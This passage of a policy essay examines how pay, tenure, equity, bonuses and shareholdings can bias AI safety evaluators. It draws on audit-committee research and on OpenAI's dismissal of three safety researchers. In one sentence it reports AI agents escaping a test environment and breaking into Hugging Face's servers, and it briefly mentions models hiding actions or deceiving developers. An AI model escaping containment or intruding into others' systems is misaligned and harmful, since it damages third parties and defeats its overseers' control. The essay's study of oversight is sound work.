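Inflation can cut a salary without anyone deciding to reduce it. If an overseer's pay is frozen at $300,000 for ten years while prices rise 3 per cent a year, her salary will end up buying what about $223,000 would have bought at the start, roughly a quarter less. Over the ten years she would lose about $360,000 in first-year money, nearly as much as the whole exposure in the original example.

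Linking the salary to consumer prices prevents inflation from eroding it, but may not keep the job attractive. If comparable specialists' pay rose 6 per cent a year and prices rose 3 per cent, an overseer whose pay only kept up with prices would earn a quarter less than those specialists after ten years. An index of technical workers' wages would follow the market more closely. Her salary should not be linked to average pay at the company she oversees, because much of that pay comes from shares, and her salary would then rise and fall with the company's success.

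A company can also leave an evaluator's job and salary alone but move half her team to another project, cut the computing time for her tests or assign the most worrying models to someone else. Her financial exposure might barely change, but people who choose this work usually want to do it properly, so the threat of losing the means to do it could influence them almost as much as a threat to their income.

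*What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) suggests that AI companies set aside funds for their safety teams that do not depend on the company's continued growth. The proposal draws on the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, which pays its costs from interest on government securities instead of asking Congress for money. The amount is difficult to set, because a fixed sum could soon be too small if the company trained twice as many models. The funding agreement might therefore set a minimum that rises with the number of models or the computing used to train them.

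Not renewing a contract is a gentler form of dismissal, because a company can do it without giving any reason. An evaluator on a series of two-year contracts faces this risk every two years. Federal Reserve governors serve staggered fourteen-year terms, so a president can't quickly replace them all. In 2024, by contrast, Caputo found that membership of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews test results and recommends safeguards, rotated every year. The company's leadership appointed the members after consulting the board, and the company's published rules gave them no protection against removal.

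A single, non-renewable term of five or six years would take away the company's power over reappointment. It would also force out experienced people in a field that has few of them, and the prospect of their next job would influence overseers more as their term neared its end. A longer term reduces both problems but prolongs the harm from a poor appointment.

### Terms for an AI overseer, and who could enforce them

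The constitutional protection for judges limits what Congress can do and places no duty on a private company. Most American employees work "at will", so their employer can dismiss them for almost any reason the law does not forbid. An AI company that wants to protect its overseers therefore has to create the protection itself, or a legislature has to require it.

| Term | Pressure it reduces | Who could enforce it |
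|---|---|---|
| Salary that follows a published wage index and cannot otherwise change | Pay cuts, withheld raises and well-timed rewards | The overseer, by suing for the difference |
| Salaries and running costs for several years paid into a trust in advance | Budget cuts and late payment | The trustees, who already hold the money |
| One fixed term that nobody can renew | The threat of not being reappointed | The overseer, by claiming pay for the rest of the term |
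| Dismissal only for listed causes and with an outsider's consent | Dismissal over an unwelcome finding | The overseer, or a regulator if the rule is a condition of a licence |
| Severance (a payment on dismissal) | Lost income afterwards | The overseer, or trustees who hold the money |

Contracts protect pay better than they protect a post. When an employer breaks an employment contract, American courts usually award compensation and seldom order the employer to take the person back. A company that had promised not to dismiss an evaluator without good cause could therefore dismiss her anyway and pay compensation. In the invented example, $800,000 would leave her no worse off and reduce her exposure to dismissal to zero. But the company would still have removed an inconvenient evaluator, for a sum that is negligible to a business worth a trillion dollars.

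Keeping the overseer in place requires a rule that makes the dismissal invalid, or a penalty large enough to deter the company. The company could write the consent rule into its governing documents, so that directors and perhaps shareholders could challenge a dismissal that ignored it. This works only if people inside the company are willing to bring the challenge. A separate legal body could employ the overseer instead, as at Meta's Oversight Board, where trustees must agree before anyone ends a member's contract. A licensing law would give the strongest protection, because a regulator could suspend the company's permission to release models until it corrected the violation.

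The list of causes for dismissal should be specific. It could include serious misconduct, inability to do the job and deliberate breach of a written confidentiality rule. A general phrase such as "loss of trust" would undo most of the protection, since almost any disagreement can lead to a loss of trust. The company should also have to pay an overseer for the rest of her term if it abolishes her post. Otherwise, it could get round the list by closing the team.

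An overseer may also choose not to enforce the terms. Someone with a mortgage may accept a settlement and promise to keep quiet, so that nobody outside the company knows about the dispute. A good agreement would therefore require the company to report every dismissal and resignation to a regulator or to the outsider who gives consent, and would not let a settlement stop the overseer from speaking to them.

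Caputo accepted that independent safety teams would slow a company's decisions and use resources it could spend elsewhere. He also noted that American courts had been turning against similar protections for officials. The courts' objection concerns the president's control of the government, so it would not stop a company from adopting such terms voluntarily. Managers have a legitimate interest in replacing people who do poor work, which is a reason to give strong tenure only to the few who sign safety findings and keep most safety researchers on ordinary contracts.

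Voluntary promises offer overseers limited protection. In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed a White House accord in which AI companies committed to working with an outside auditor or evaluator. President Trump called the commitments "morally binding". *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch 2026), a commentary by Koch and two co-authors, objected that under such a voluntary arrangement a company shares only what it wants to. All three support AI whistleblowers, so they are not neutral observers, but an accord with no penalties would give a dismissed overseer no grounds to sue.

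### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff at about the time of the accord. In July 2026 some of the company's AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked METR to investigate. Two of the dismissed staff, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, worked on the investigation, Korbak as OpenAI's technical contact for METR. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager on the safety team.

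OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it had fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company described a pattern of misconduct but gave no specific reasons, and did not connect the dismissals with METR or the Hugging Face incident.

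Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, relays a report that OpenAI checked the researchers' personal phones. It reportedly found that they had switched on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. People use that setting to hide things, but also as an ordinary security habit. Either way, it can destroy evidence of whether anyone shared something they shouldn't have.

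In an open letter to OpenAI's oversight groups, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that they did not believe they had ever exceeded the mandates of their jobs in dealing with outsiders. They described the Hugging Face investigation as unprecedented and said OpenAI was still developing its policies during it. They also denied being the source of a press leak about harder-to-monitor AI systems.

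Korbak said OpenAI told him, in conversation, not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. Balesni, who was working on an agreement between companies to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring, said OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He said he had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, she had been given access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. She said she then opened a sensitive message by accident and reported this within minutes.

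Outsiders lack the evidence to decide between these accounts, and both could be partly right. An employee can break a confidentiality rule while doing valuable safety work, and an employer can enforce the rule more strictly against people it finds inconvenient. It would help to know how OpenAI treated other staff who made similar mistakes, the kind of comparison the Supreme Court made in *Hatter*.

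An indexed salary would have made no difference, because OpenAI ended the jobs rather than cutting their pay. A fixed term might have entitled the three to pay for its remaining years, but only if an arbitrator or court found the dismissals unjustified. Severance could have covered their living costs during a dispute, but the company would probably have withheld it if the contract made an exception for misconduct. An independent person would therefore need to decide whether that exception applied.

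A list of permitted causes would not necessarily have prevented the dismissals either, because OpenAI alleged mishandling of confidential information, which belongs on any sensible list. It matters more whether the rule was clear beforehand. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Written permission for each project, naming whom an employee may speak to and what kinds of information they may discuss, would protect careful staff and make a real breach easier to prove.

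A fair procedure might also have helped. The three wrote that they had heard rumours of an allegation about a board-level memo, but that OpenAI had never put the allegation to them. A contract could require the company to give its reasons in writing and let the overseer answer them before anyone decides.

An outsider's consent would probably have mattered most. OpenAI would have had to show its evidence to someone bound by confidentiality but with no stake in the outcome. If the evidence was strong, that person's agreement would have defended the company better than its own statements did. OpenAI would also have needed a way to act quickly, since no company should have to let a suspected leaker keep access to its systems for weeks. It could have suspended access immediately while continuing full pay, with a deadline of perhaps 30 days so that the suspension did not become a removal in practice.

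Existing law offers less protection. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, quotes Charlie Bullock, a senior policy director at the research group LawAI, who explained that the law protects whistleblowers in California from dismissal for disclosing information to the government or within their company, but not for disclosing it to private outsiders or the press. Bullock thought this distinction was probably right. He withheld judgement on the OpenAI dismissals because he did not know what the researchers had shared.

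A company that invites in embedded evaluators asks its staff to talk to them, but an employee who tells them too much may have no legal protection, because the evaluators are private outsiders. An agreement between the company and the evaluators could provide much of the missing protection by treating safety information given to them as if the employee had reported it internally. The company could still forbid staff to pass on unrelated secrets.

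Political pressure is another possible source of enforcement. According to Constantin, twenty House Democrats wrote to OpenAI's chief executive on 29 October. They asked him to promise not to dismiss staff who share safety information, and to explain what the three dismissed employees had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They gave him until 13 November to answer 11 sets of questions. Such a letter can embarrass a company, but it does not oblige it to reply or reinstate anyone.

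The dismissals may also affect people who kept their jobs. Korbak et al. wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. If the invented evaluator worked at a company where something similar had happened, she might raise her estimate of the added chance of dismissal from 15 to 25 percentage points. Her expected loss from dismissal would then rise from $120,000 to $200,000, although nobody had threatened her. This could happen even if the company had dismissed her colleagues for good reason, because she could not tell. If an independent reviewer published a short finding, with the confidential details removed, she could judge whether doing her job put her at risk.

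## Choosing between cash, shares and bonuses

An overseer whose salary and post are protected still has a stake in the company's fortunes if it also pays her in shares. The hypothetical evaluator with $1.8 million of shares would still lose $180,000 by recommending a delay. Most of the evidence on how shares affect overseers comes from audit committees, the small groups of directors who oversee a company's accounts and hire its outside auditor. American auditors may not own shares in the public companies they audit, yet most large companies pay the directors who supervise those auditors partly in shares or options.

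### Directors who oversee company accounts

If equity makes these directors lenient, their companies' accounts should contain more errors. Archambeault, DeZoort and Hermanson (2008), in *Audit Committee Incentive Compensation and Accounting Restatements*, compared 153 companies that had restated their accounts because of error or fraud with 153 that had not. They found that both short-term and long-term options were associated with more restatements. They had expected this of short-term options, since directors could profit from a brief rise in the share price, but had expected long-term options to make a restatement less likely.

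Shares may work differently from options. Lynch and Williams (2012), in *Does Equity Compensation Compromise Audit Committee Independence?*, studied earnings management, the use of discretion in accounting rules to make profits look the way managers want. Companies did more of it where audit committee members received options, and less where members received shares. Vested options accounted for the first result, and restricted shares, which the holder cannot sell until later, accounted for the second.

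One reason for the difference is that an option can make a bad gamble attractive. Suppose a share trades at $83, and launching a doubtful model is equally likely to send the price to $103 or to $43. The average outcome is $73, so a shareholder should expect to lose $10 a share. Someone with an option to buy at $83 gains $20 in the good case and doesn't use the option in the bad one, for an average gain of $10 (ignoring what the option might be worth later). An evaluator with new options would therefore have a financial reason to support a launch that one with shares would have reason to oppose. A company that insists on giving its risk staff equity should at least prefer restricted shares to new options.

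Audit committees decide how much to pay the auditor, and a lower fee usually buys less checking. Liu, Lobo and Yu (2021), in *Is Audit Committee Equity Compensation Related to Audit Fees?*, studied 3,685 firm-years (a firm-year is one company in one year) from 2007 to 2015 and found that committees that received more of their pay in equity paid their auditors less. An equity share about 21 percentage points higher was associated with a fee $59,104 lower, or roughly 1.7 per cent of the average fee. The link disappeared where the company faced a high risk of lawsuits, where the committee included many accounting experts, and where the auditor had strong bargaining power.

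A more recent comparison suggests that managers' equity may matter more than overseers'. Jain, Adegbite and Nguyen (2026), in *‘No’ to stock-based compensation for directors*, matched 354 American companies facing shareholder lawsuits over misleading accounts with 354 similar companies. Directors of the accused companies received 50 per cent of their pay in shares and options, against 46 per cent at the others. After the researchers adjusted for other differences, the link between equity pay and lawsuits was significant only at the 10 per cent level, a weak standard. The link came from executive directors, who are managers with seats on the board, and was not significant for independent directors. An AI company that paid its evaluators in cash but left its executives' equity pay unchanged might therefore address only the smaller part of the problem.

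Jain and colleagues cite *Is there an association between director option compensation and the likelihood of misstatement?* (Cullinan, Du and Wright, 2008) for the idea that options can align outside directors with the managers they supervise instead of with shareholders. Directors and managers then both gain from a high share price, so neither has much reason to correct a misstatement that raises it.

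### Why the link may not be causal

None of these researchers could assign directors' pay at random, so something other than pay may explain the pattern. A fast-growing company might pay directors in options to save cash and also make more accounting mistakes because its business keeps changing. Managers who want a compliant board might influence both the choice of directors and their pay. The outcomes are ambiguous too. A restatement can mean that a careful committee found an old error, and a low audit fee can mean that the auditor has less to do because the committee watches the accounts well.

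Liu and colleagues tested some of these possibilities. Companies that paid more equity had more restatements, and the restatements were somewhat more likely to be severe. If equity made committees more careful, those companies should have had better accounts. When the researchers compared each company with itself over time, which removes any lasting difference between companies, the estimated effect fell by more than half, to about $26,000 per audit, and was significant only at the 10 per cent level. Much of the original gap was probably due to other characteristics of companies that pay directors heavily in equity.

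Other research favours shareholding. McClain (2012), in *Outside Director Equity Compensation And The Monitoring Of Management*, followed companies that had just started paying outside directors in equity. Those that paid a larger proportion in equity had less earnings management and higher share returns, though these differences did not appear until the third year. Bolton (2014), in *Audit committee performance*, found that large American companies performed better from 1998 to 2008 when audit committee members owned more shares, while the committee's formal independence made no difference. The usual explanation is that directors with no financial stake have little reason to examine the accounts closely or challenge the chief executive.

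Here too the cause may run the other way, since directors may buy shares when they expect the company to do well. Bolton's result held after a statistical adjustment for this. But *The Influence of Director Stock Ownership and Board Discussion Transparency on Financial Reporting Quality* (Rose, Mazza and colleagues, 2013) cites research on the years 2003 to 2005 that linked better later performance to the shares outside directors chose to hold, but not to those they were required to hold. An AI company that required its overseers to own shares would be relying on the kind of shareholding for which that research found no link.

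The studies also measure success in a way that suits audit committees better than AI overseers. An audit committee protects shareholders, so owning shares gives its members a reason to do the job well. But an AI overseer has to protect many people who own no shares, and a high share return is not evidence that she has done so.

### Experiments with shares and publicity

Experiments avoid self-selection because the researchers decide who gets which kind of pay. Magilke, Mayhew and Pike (2009), in *Are Independent Audit-Committee Members Objective?*, had students play audit committee members under three pay schemes. Those with no stock-like pay were the most objective. Participants whose pay rose with the wealth of current shareholders favoured reports that helped those shareholders at the expense of future ones, and participants whose pay rose with the wealth of future shareholders did the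 reverse.

Restricted shares may replace a bias towards good news with a bias towards bad news, because a director who cannot sell for years has interests close to a future shareholder's. Many people would accept that trade-off in an AI overseer, but a company that learns to expect exaggerated warnings will start to ignore them.

Rose and colleagues used 72 real directors and also tested whether publicity would change their behaviour. Each director read about an imaginary company whose managers wanted to record $2.2 million of revenue from long-term contracts, although the head of internal audit had strong evidence for only $1.4 million. Half the directors read that they had to own shares worth at least four times their yearly cash pay, and the rest that they owned none. Some read that shareholders would see detailed minutes of the discussion, and others that shareholders would not. The directors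 then rated how likely they were to side with the managers.

| | Minutes stay private | Shareholders see the minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Director owns shares | 62.5% | 33.9% |
| Director owns no shares | 37.0% | 45.9% |

In private, directors with shares were far more willing to accept the managers' figure. Publicity cut their support almost in half, apparently because they feared looking selfish. Directors without shares became slightly more willing to back the managers in public, perhaps because they worried that a public dispute would hurt the share price. That change was small enough to be chance. Each group had only 17 to 20 directors, and the shares were imaginary.

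An AI company could use this result by publishing its evaluators' reasoning and shareholdings. It will often refuse because the reasoning draws on confidential evidence of the kind Anthropic removed from METR's report. The private column is therefore the more realistic guide to how in-house evaluators with shares would behave.

### In-house lawyers and bank risk staff

A company's chief lawyer resembles an in-house AI evaluator more closely than a director does, because the lawyer works full-time for managers and may have to block their plans. *Corporate general counsel and financial reporting quality* compares companies whose chief lawyer was among the five best-paid officers with companies whose chief lawyer was not. The comparison is based on the level of pay, not shares alone, though these lawyers were paid similarly to the chief executive and finance chief. Companies with highly paid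 lawyers had more aggressive accounting, including in the money they set aside for lawsuits, but the lawyers still helped keep them within the accounting rules.

The lawyers seem to have tolerated moderate aggression, but not anything that might end their careers. An AI evaluator paid like an executive might likewise block a launch that broke a written safety rule but approve one in a grey area. Since so much evidence about advanced models is open to interpretation, that grey area could include most of the important decisions.

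Bank regulators have made rules to address a similar conflict, in which a risk manager whose bonus comes from a trading desk's profits loses money by stopping the desk's trades. In 2009 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates financial regulation, published principles for bankers' pay. They require risk control staff to be independent, have proper authority, and receive pay that does not depend on the business areas they oversee. The European Banking Authority, an EU agency, built on this approach in its *Guidelines on sound remuneration policies under CRD* (2021), under which the pay of risk, compliance and internal audit staff should be mostly fixed. According to the FSB, banks have generally gone further in carrying out the international principles than insurers and asset managers.

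In an AI company, the equivalent would be to stop the head of a product division from setting the risk team's bonuses or paying them from the division's profits. A committee of independent directors could set the bonuses instead, using goals for the team's own work. This would cost little, and any AI company could do it now.

The bank approach would not go far enough, however, at a company that sells little except AI models. Bank rules separate a risk manager's pay from the results of the unit she checks, but not from those of the whole bank. The FSB's *Compensation Practices* describes the general aim as aligning employees with the firm's long-term profits. At a large bank, the unit's fortunes differ from the firm's, because stopping one desk's trades may barely affect the share price. At Anthropic or OpenAI, owning company shares is nearly the same as having a stake in the leading model.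 The bank approach would fit a more varied company such as Alphabet better.

### Holmström and Milgrom's result on bonuses

A company that rules out shares may still want to reward good work with a cash bonus. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 why this can backfire when an employer can measure only part of a job.

In a simple version of their model, an employee divides her time between two tasks. The employer can measure the results of task A but not those of task B, so it pays:

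**pay = fixed salary + bonus rate × measured output of A**

The employee is willing to work a normal week for her salary and finds tasks A and B equally tiring. If the bonus rate for A is zero, she has no reason to prefer either task and divides her time as the employer asks. With any positive rate, each hour she moves from B to A raises her pay without tiring her more, so she spends all her time on A. She will do both tasks only if an extra hour on either earns her the same. An extra hour on B earns nothing because nobody can measure her work on B, so if B is essential, the best bonus rate for A is also zero.

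Suppose an evaluator spends 20 hours a week running standard tests, which take an hour each, and 20 hours investigating strange results. If the company paid her a bonus of $50 per completed test, she could earn an extra $1,000 a week by running tests instead of investigating. The company would then get twice as many tests, but it wouldn't find out why, for example, a model seemed to hide its actions.

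Real employees don't usually respond so completely. Many evaluators would go on investigating out of curiosity or professional pride, so a small bonus might shift only a few hours. The prospect of promotion didn't lead the SEC's lawyers to just file easy cases, but the courts that heard those cases were partly measuring quality. The result also holds only if the employee will work properly for a flat salary. If she won't, the employer has to accept some distortion in return for effort.

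Holmström and Milgrom also suggested dividing jobs so that easy-to-measure and hard-to-measure tasks go to different people. An AI company could pay technicians a modest bonus for running standard tests correctly and pay the people who interpret the results a flat salary. The two groups would need to talk constantly, because technicians paid this way have little reason to mention an odd result that would slow their work.

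### Bonuses for releases, problems and forecasts

A bonus for releasing models on time pays the overseer to approve them. If she would receive $50,000 for an on-time launch and her objection would certainly delay it, the bonus adds $50,000 to what she stands to lose by objecting. A company-wide bonus tied to revenue has a similar effect. So does a seemingly harmless target, such as finishing every evaluation before the launch date, because she can meet it more easily if she doesn't investigate strange results.

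Paying an overseer for each problem she finds encourages her to raise alarms and to look for problems that are quick to find. Suppose each confirmed problem earns $5,000. A shallow fault that takes 10 hours to find pays $500 an hour, while a 200-hour investigation into whether a model deceives its developers pays $25 an hour at best. She also earns nothing for correctly concluding that a model is safe, and gains by reporting one fault as three. Paying more for serious problems makes deep investigations more attractive, but it also gives her a reason to exaggerate how serious a problem is. Bonuses for finding problems are safer for faults that an outsider can reproduce, like a flaw in a company's login system, than for judgements about what a model might do.

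Rewarding accurate forecasts looks neutral, because it can pay the overseer equally well for predicting danger and for predicting safety. A common formula is:

**bonus = $10,000 × (1 − (p − x)²)**

Here *p* is the probability she gave to an event, such as a serious incident within a year of launch, and *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Under this formula, she earns the most on average by stating what she believes, but she loses little by hiding a small risk.

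| Risk she believes in | Average bonus if she states it | Average bonus if she states zero | Cost of hiding the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $8,400 | $8,000 | $400 |
| 5% | $9,525 | $9,500 | $25 |
| 1% | $9,901 | $9,900 | $1 |

If she also stood to lose $180,000 on her shares by reporting a 5 per cent risk, the company would have to raise the maximum bonus from $10,000 to $72 million for honest reporting to leave her better off. Accuracy pay is therefore useful only for an overseer who is already well insulated. Other formulas penalise false confidence about rare events more heavily, but the penalties can exceed what any employee could pay.

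A forecast that prevents an accident is also hard to score, because if the company delays the launch, the accident never happens and the overseer looks wrong. The company could cancel the bet whenever it cancels the launch, but she would then lose a likely bonus of about $9,500 by stopping a launch. It should pay her average bonus in those cases. Even then, a harm that takes ten years to appear will come too late to affect her pay. Forecast bonuses work best on narrow questions with quick answers, such as whether a second team will reproduce a test result, which is close to what the Gujarat auditors' accuracy pay rewarded.

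A bolder scheme would pay evaluators almost nothing until events proved them right and then give them a fortune. Only people with savings could support themselves in the meantime. Others would need money from somebody else, who might have an interest in their findings.

### Warnings that cost the overseer money

Paying evaluators in cash, as Scholl proposes, can make their warnings less persuasive, and higher salaries can't fix that. If an evaluator with $10 million of shares says a launch should wait, her colleagues know that she expects to lose perhaps $1 million by saying so, which is a good reason to take her seriously. Economists call this a costly signal, an act that persuades people because it is expensive. A warning from someone who loses nothing by giving it might come from carelessness, ideology or a wish for attention.

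The objection is correct that shares can make a warning more credible, but this is partly because they reduce the number of true warnings. As an example with invented figures, suppose an evaluator reviews 100 models, 10 of which are dangerous.

| | Paid in cash | Paid in shares |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings about the 10 dangerous models | 9 | 4 |
| Warnings about the 90 safe models | 18 | 2 |
| Chance that a warning is right | 33% | 67% |
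| Chance that a model with no warning is dangerous | 1.4% | 6.4% |

Paying the evaluator in shares rather than cash doubles the chance that a warning is right, but it also lets five more dangerous models through and makes the absence of a warning much weaker evidence that a model is safe. Cash causes 16 more false alarms, so it is the better choice if missing a dangerous model is more than about three times as bad as delaying a safe one. That is clearly true for the disasters that worry people most about advanced AI, but it may not be true for a fault that leads to a week of customer complaints.

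Outsiders seem to discount favourable reports from people whose pay depends on the company's performance. *Does Incentive-Based Compensation for Chief Internal Auditors Impact Objectivity?* found higher outside audit fees at companies that tied internal auditors' pay to company performance, especially when that pay came in shares or options. Outside auditors probably trusted the internal work less and did more checking themselves. If an AI company pays its evaluators in shares, regulators and customers may likewise give less weight to a clean report from them.

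The signal also depends on the evaluator caring about money. If she is so principled that losing $1 million doesn't trouble her, her colleagues learn little from the loss about how sure she is. If the loss does trouble her, the prospect of it can also bias her reading of the evidence. Shares therefore do the least harm when held by people whose financial sacrifice is least informative.

A company can also make warnings credible by agreeing beforehand which test results will delay a launch, keeping full logs and having a second team repeat the important tests. Nobody should then need to judge a warning by how much it hurt the person who gave it. Companies often fall short of this, and nobody can write thresholds for dangers they haven't imagined, so personal sacrifice may still persuade people where evidence alone would not. But an evaluator paid in cash can still make a sacrifice by resigning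 from a well-paid job, and she can save that for a case that warrants it instead of losing money over every unwelcome finding.

### Trust between evaluators and their colleagues

Paying evaluators differently might also separate them from the people they work with. Engineers may listen more readily to an evaluator who shares their hopes for the company, and over lunch may tell her about problems they would never put in a report. If only the risk team is paid entirely in cash, others could start to see its members as outsiders who want to slow everyone down. Good researchers might refuse to join the team because they would have to give up future share grants.

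This worry is plausible, but trust also comes from working together every day, and it is hard to know how much shared ownership adds. Loyalty can also bias judgement. In the experiments by Moore and colleagues, agents leaned towards their clients even on a flat fee, so an evaluator who feels strongly that she belongs to the company may need more protection from bias. Bank risk staff already have separate pay rules, so the arrangement is at least workable.

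The company can reduce the separation by offering cash equal in value to the shares it replaces and by keeping evaluators in the same offices and meetings as the engineers. It could also apply the rule to everyone who must approve a launch, including executives. Cash pay would then be a condition of holding that power and would not single out safety staff as people the company distrusts. But executives with billions of dollars in shares are unlikely to volunteer, and an annual cash salary would not affect the shares they already own.

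### What cash would cost for a team of 50

Giving a 50-person risk team cash in place of OpenAI's average stock pay of $1.5 million each would cost $75 million a year. If each member's stock pay were $500,000, it would cost $25 million. The larger sum is less than 0.01 per cent of the value of a company worth $1 trillion.

Most of this isn't an extra cost to the company's owners, because the company no longer has to give the shares away. It could sell them to investors for roughly $75 million and pay the team with the proceeds. The extra cost depends on how evaluators value cash compared with shares. Cautious evaluators might accept 20 per cent less in cash, which would save $15 million a year, because cash is certain and they can invest it more widely. Those who expect the share price to rise sharply might demand 30 per cent more, which would add $22.5 million.

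Paying evaluators in cash would be harder to sustain if the share price rose. If the price doubled before colleagues' shares vested, a $1.5 million grant would be worth $3 million, while an evaluator who had taken cash would still have $1.5 million. Some evaluators would leave or ask to change teams, and linking their salaries to an outside wage index would not fully make up the difference.

A start-up can less easily replace shares with cash. If it spends $100 million a year, paying $25 million in cash instead of shares would use a quarter of its budget, and raising that money from new investors could take months. It could start with the few people who sign safety findings. Paying five of them $500,000 each in cash instead of shares would cost $2.5 million.

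## Removing shares the overseer already holds

Paying an evaluator in cash from now on leaves her with the shares she already owns. If she holds company shares worth $2 million and a delay would cut the share price by 10 per cent, recommending the delay would cost her $200,000.

Many of the people best able to judge AI systems own shares in AI companies, because they learned the work at companies that paid them partly in shares. Brundage and colleagues warn that excluding every expert with such shares could leave too few qualified auditors. Kalkar and colleagues describe the pool of evaluators as small and overlapping heavily with company staff. Evaluators and company staff often share friends and professional networks, so an evaluator who owns no shares may be married to someone who does.

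There are five common remedies, and they leave very different amounts of exposure.

| Remedy for a $2 million holding | What a 10 per cent fall would still cost her |
|---|---|
| Sell everything | Nothing |
| Put the shares in a blind trust | $200,000 until the trustee sells them |
| Recusal (stepping aside from decisions about the company) | $200,000, but she takes no part in the decision |
| Disclose the holding | $200,000 |
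| Make a binding pledge to donate 80 per cent | $40,000, while the charity loses $160,000 |

### Sale and blind trusts

Selling the shares is the only remedy in the table that reliably brings this part of her exposure to zero. She cannot sell unvested shares, so the company would have to cancel those and promise her a fixed amount of cash instead. After the sale, she could still lose her job or a future one. If the shares carry votes, she gives those up as well, which some safety-minded staff may regret, although one employee's votes rarely decide anything.

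In a blind trust, a trustee manages the owner's investments without telling her what the trust buys and sells. This suits a rich official with dozens of investments, who soon loses track of what she owns. It does little for an evaluator who puts in $2 million of one company's shares, because she knows what the trust holds until the trustee sells the shares. American ethics rules therefore treat a federal official as still having an interest in the original assets until the trustee tells her they are gone.

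The trustee could have instructions to sell all the shares within three months and then confirm the sale. But the overseer could get the same result more cheaply by selling the shares herself and buying a broad fund. If a contract forbids her to sell, it will usually bind the trustee too.

Trusts can also create a conflict for someone who owns nothing in them. Under the PCAOB's *ET Section 100*, an auditor who acts as trustee for somebody else can lose her independence if the trust has a stake in her client and she makes its investment decisions, or if more than 10 per cent of the trust's assets are in the client. An AI evaluator who manages a relative's trust should therefore declare the trust along with her own shares.

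### Who has to step aside

The rules for outside evaluators differ mainly in how many people they exclude. Brundage and colleagues recommend that the lead auditor hold no direct equity in the company being audited. Other members of the audit team may hold shares but should disclose them. AEF-1, a 2025 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, is stricter. As Kalkar and colleagues describe it, nobody should evaluate a company in which they or an immediate family member hold direct equity. A specialist whose husband owns $2 million of Anthropic shares could therefore help audit Anthropic under the first rule, provided she did not lead the audit, but not under the second.

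Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) excludes anyone with a "financial interest" in the organisation under evaluation. That phrase could cover a consulting contract as well as shares. The standard in the European Union is still unsettled; in mid-2026 the European Commission was recruiting experts for a workshop on how independent outside evaluators should be.

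Counting the family's shares makes sense because a couple usually pools its wealth, but it can also catch people who don't know they have a conflict. The D.C. Bar's *Recusal Policy* (2026), which covers board members of the lawyers' association in Washington, counts a relative's interest only if the member knows about it. A member can't be biased by an interest she doesn't know about, but this rule gives her a reason not to ask. An AI evaluator should have to ask her spouse about any shares once a year and record the answer.

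The main drawback of recusal is lost expertise. Suppose a panel of five reviews a model that may be hiding its actions, and only one member has studied this kind of deception closely. If she used to work for the company and still owns its shares, recusal leaves the decision to four people who understand the evidence less well. They may rely more on the company's explanation, which would be worse than listening to a biased expert. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) consider a blanket exclusion of people with past company ties impractical, and propose that evaluators disclose and manage such conflicts instead.

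As a compromise, Brundage and colleagues suggest that recent company employees could work as subcontractors on a narrow technical task. The panel could likewise let its expert explain the test results and answer questions before she leaves the room. She could still influence the others through what she chose to emphasise, so a second specialist should check her account where one exists. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that a lead auditor might be a front for a subcontractor who does all the real work. They propose that lead auditors sign their findings, and cite evidence that signatures improved results in financial auditing.

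Recusal works badly inside a company, where nearly everyone on the risk team may own shares. If they all stepped aside, almost nobody would be left to judge the model. If a strict rule disqualifies outside evaluators whose family members own shares, a company could get rid of a troublesome evaluator by hiring her husband and giving him shares. Her employer should then be able to ask for a delay while it finds a replacement or her husband gives up the shares.

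### Disclosure and pledges

Disclosure leaves the whole holding in place, and the experiments on conflicts of interest suggest that readers struggle to correct for what they learn. Specific disclosure helps more. RAND's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Public Health Service-Funded Research* requires investigators to report holdings above $5,000 in companies related to their work, whether or not the companies are publicly traded. A threshold that low makes sense for deciding who must report, but a published statement that an evaluator owns "more than $5,000" could mean $6,000 or $6 million. The public version should therefore give a range.

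The disclosure should also appear where readers will see it. SecureBio, which tests what AI models can do in biology and helped write AEF-1, states in each public report whether it received funding for the work and discloses other relevant conflicts.

A promise to donate shares changes little if the owner can withdraw it. She might intend to give away 80 per cent and still feel the loss when the price falls, since she could decide to keep more. A binding pledge moves the loss on the pledged shares to the charity, but how much bias this removes depends on how strongly she feels about the cause. Someone who has promised $1.6 million to malaria treatment may mind losing a tenth of it nearly as much as if the money were her own.

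A better option is to give the shares immediately to a charity that will sell them at once. Under American law, the donor normally owes no capital gains tax on the shares and can often deduct their value from her taxable income. The charity should not be one that evaluates her employer. METR's rules already forbid such gifts.

### The law for American officials

Federal law makes it a crime for an executive branch official to take part in a particular matter that would directly and predictably affect her finances, or those of her spouse or minor children. Testing one company's model would normally count as such a matter. A tester at CAISI who owned $2 million of Anthropic shares could not work on Claude unless she sold them or obtained a waiver. Exemptions cover diversified funds and small holdings of listed shares, generally up to $15,000 when a matter involves specific companies.

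Selling can mean a large tax bill, so Congress lets officials postpone it with a certificate of divestiture. The process has four steps:

1. The official's agency confirms that she needs to sell to avoid a conflict.
2. The Office of Government Ethics issues the certificate. She must have it before she sells.
3. She sells the shares and, within 60 days, puts the proceeds into US government bonds or an approved diversified fund.
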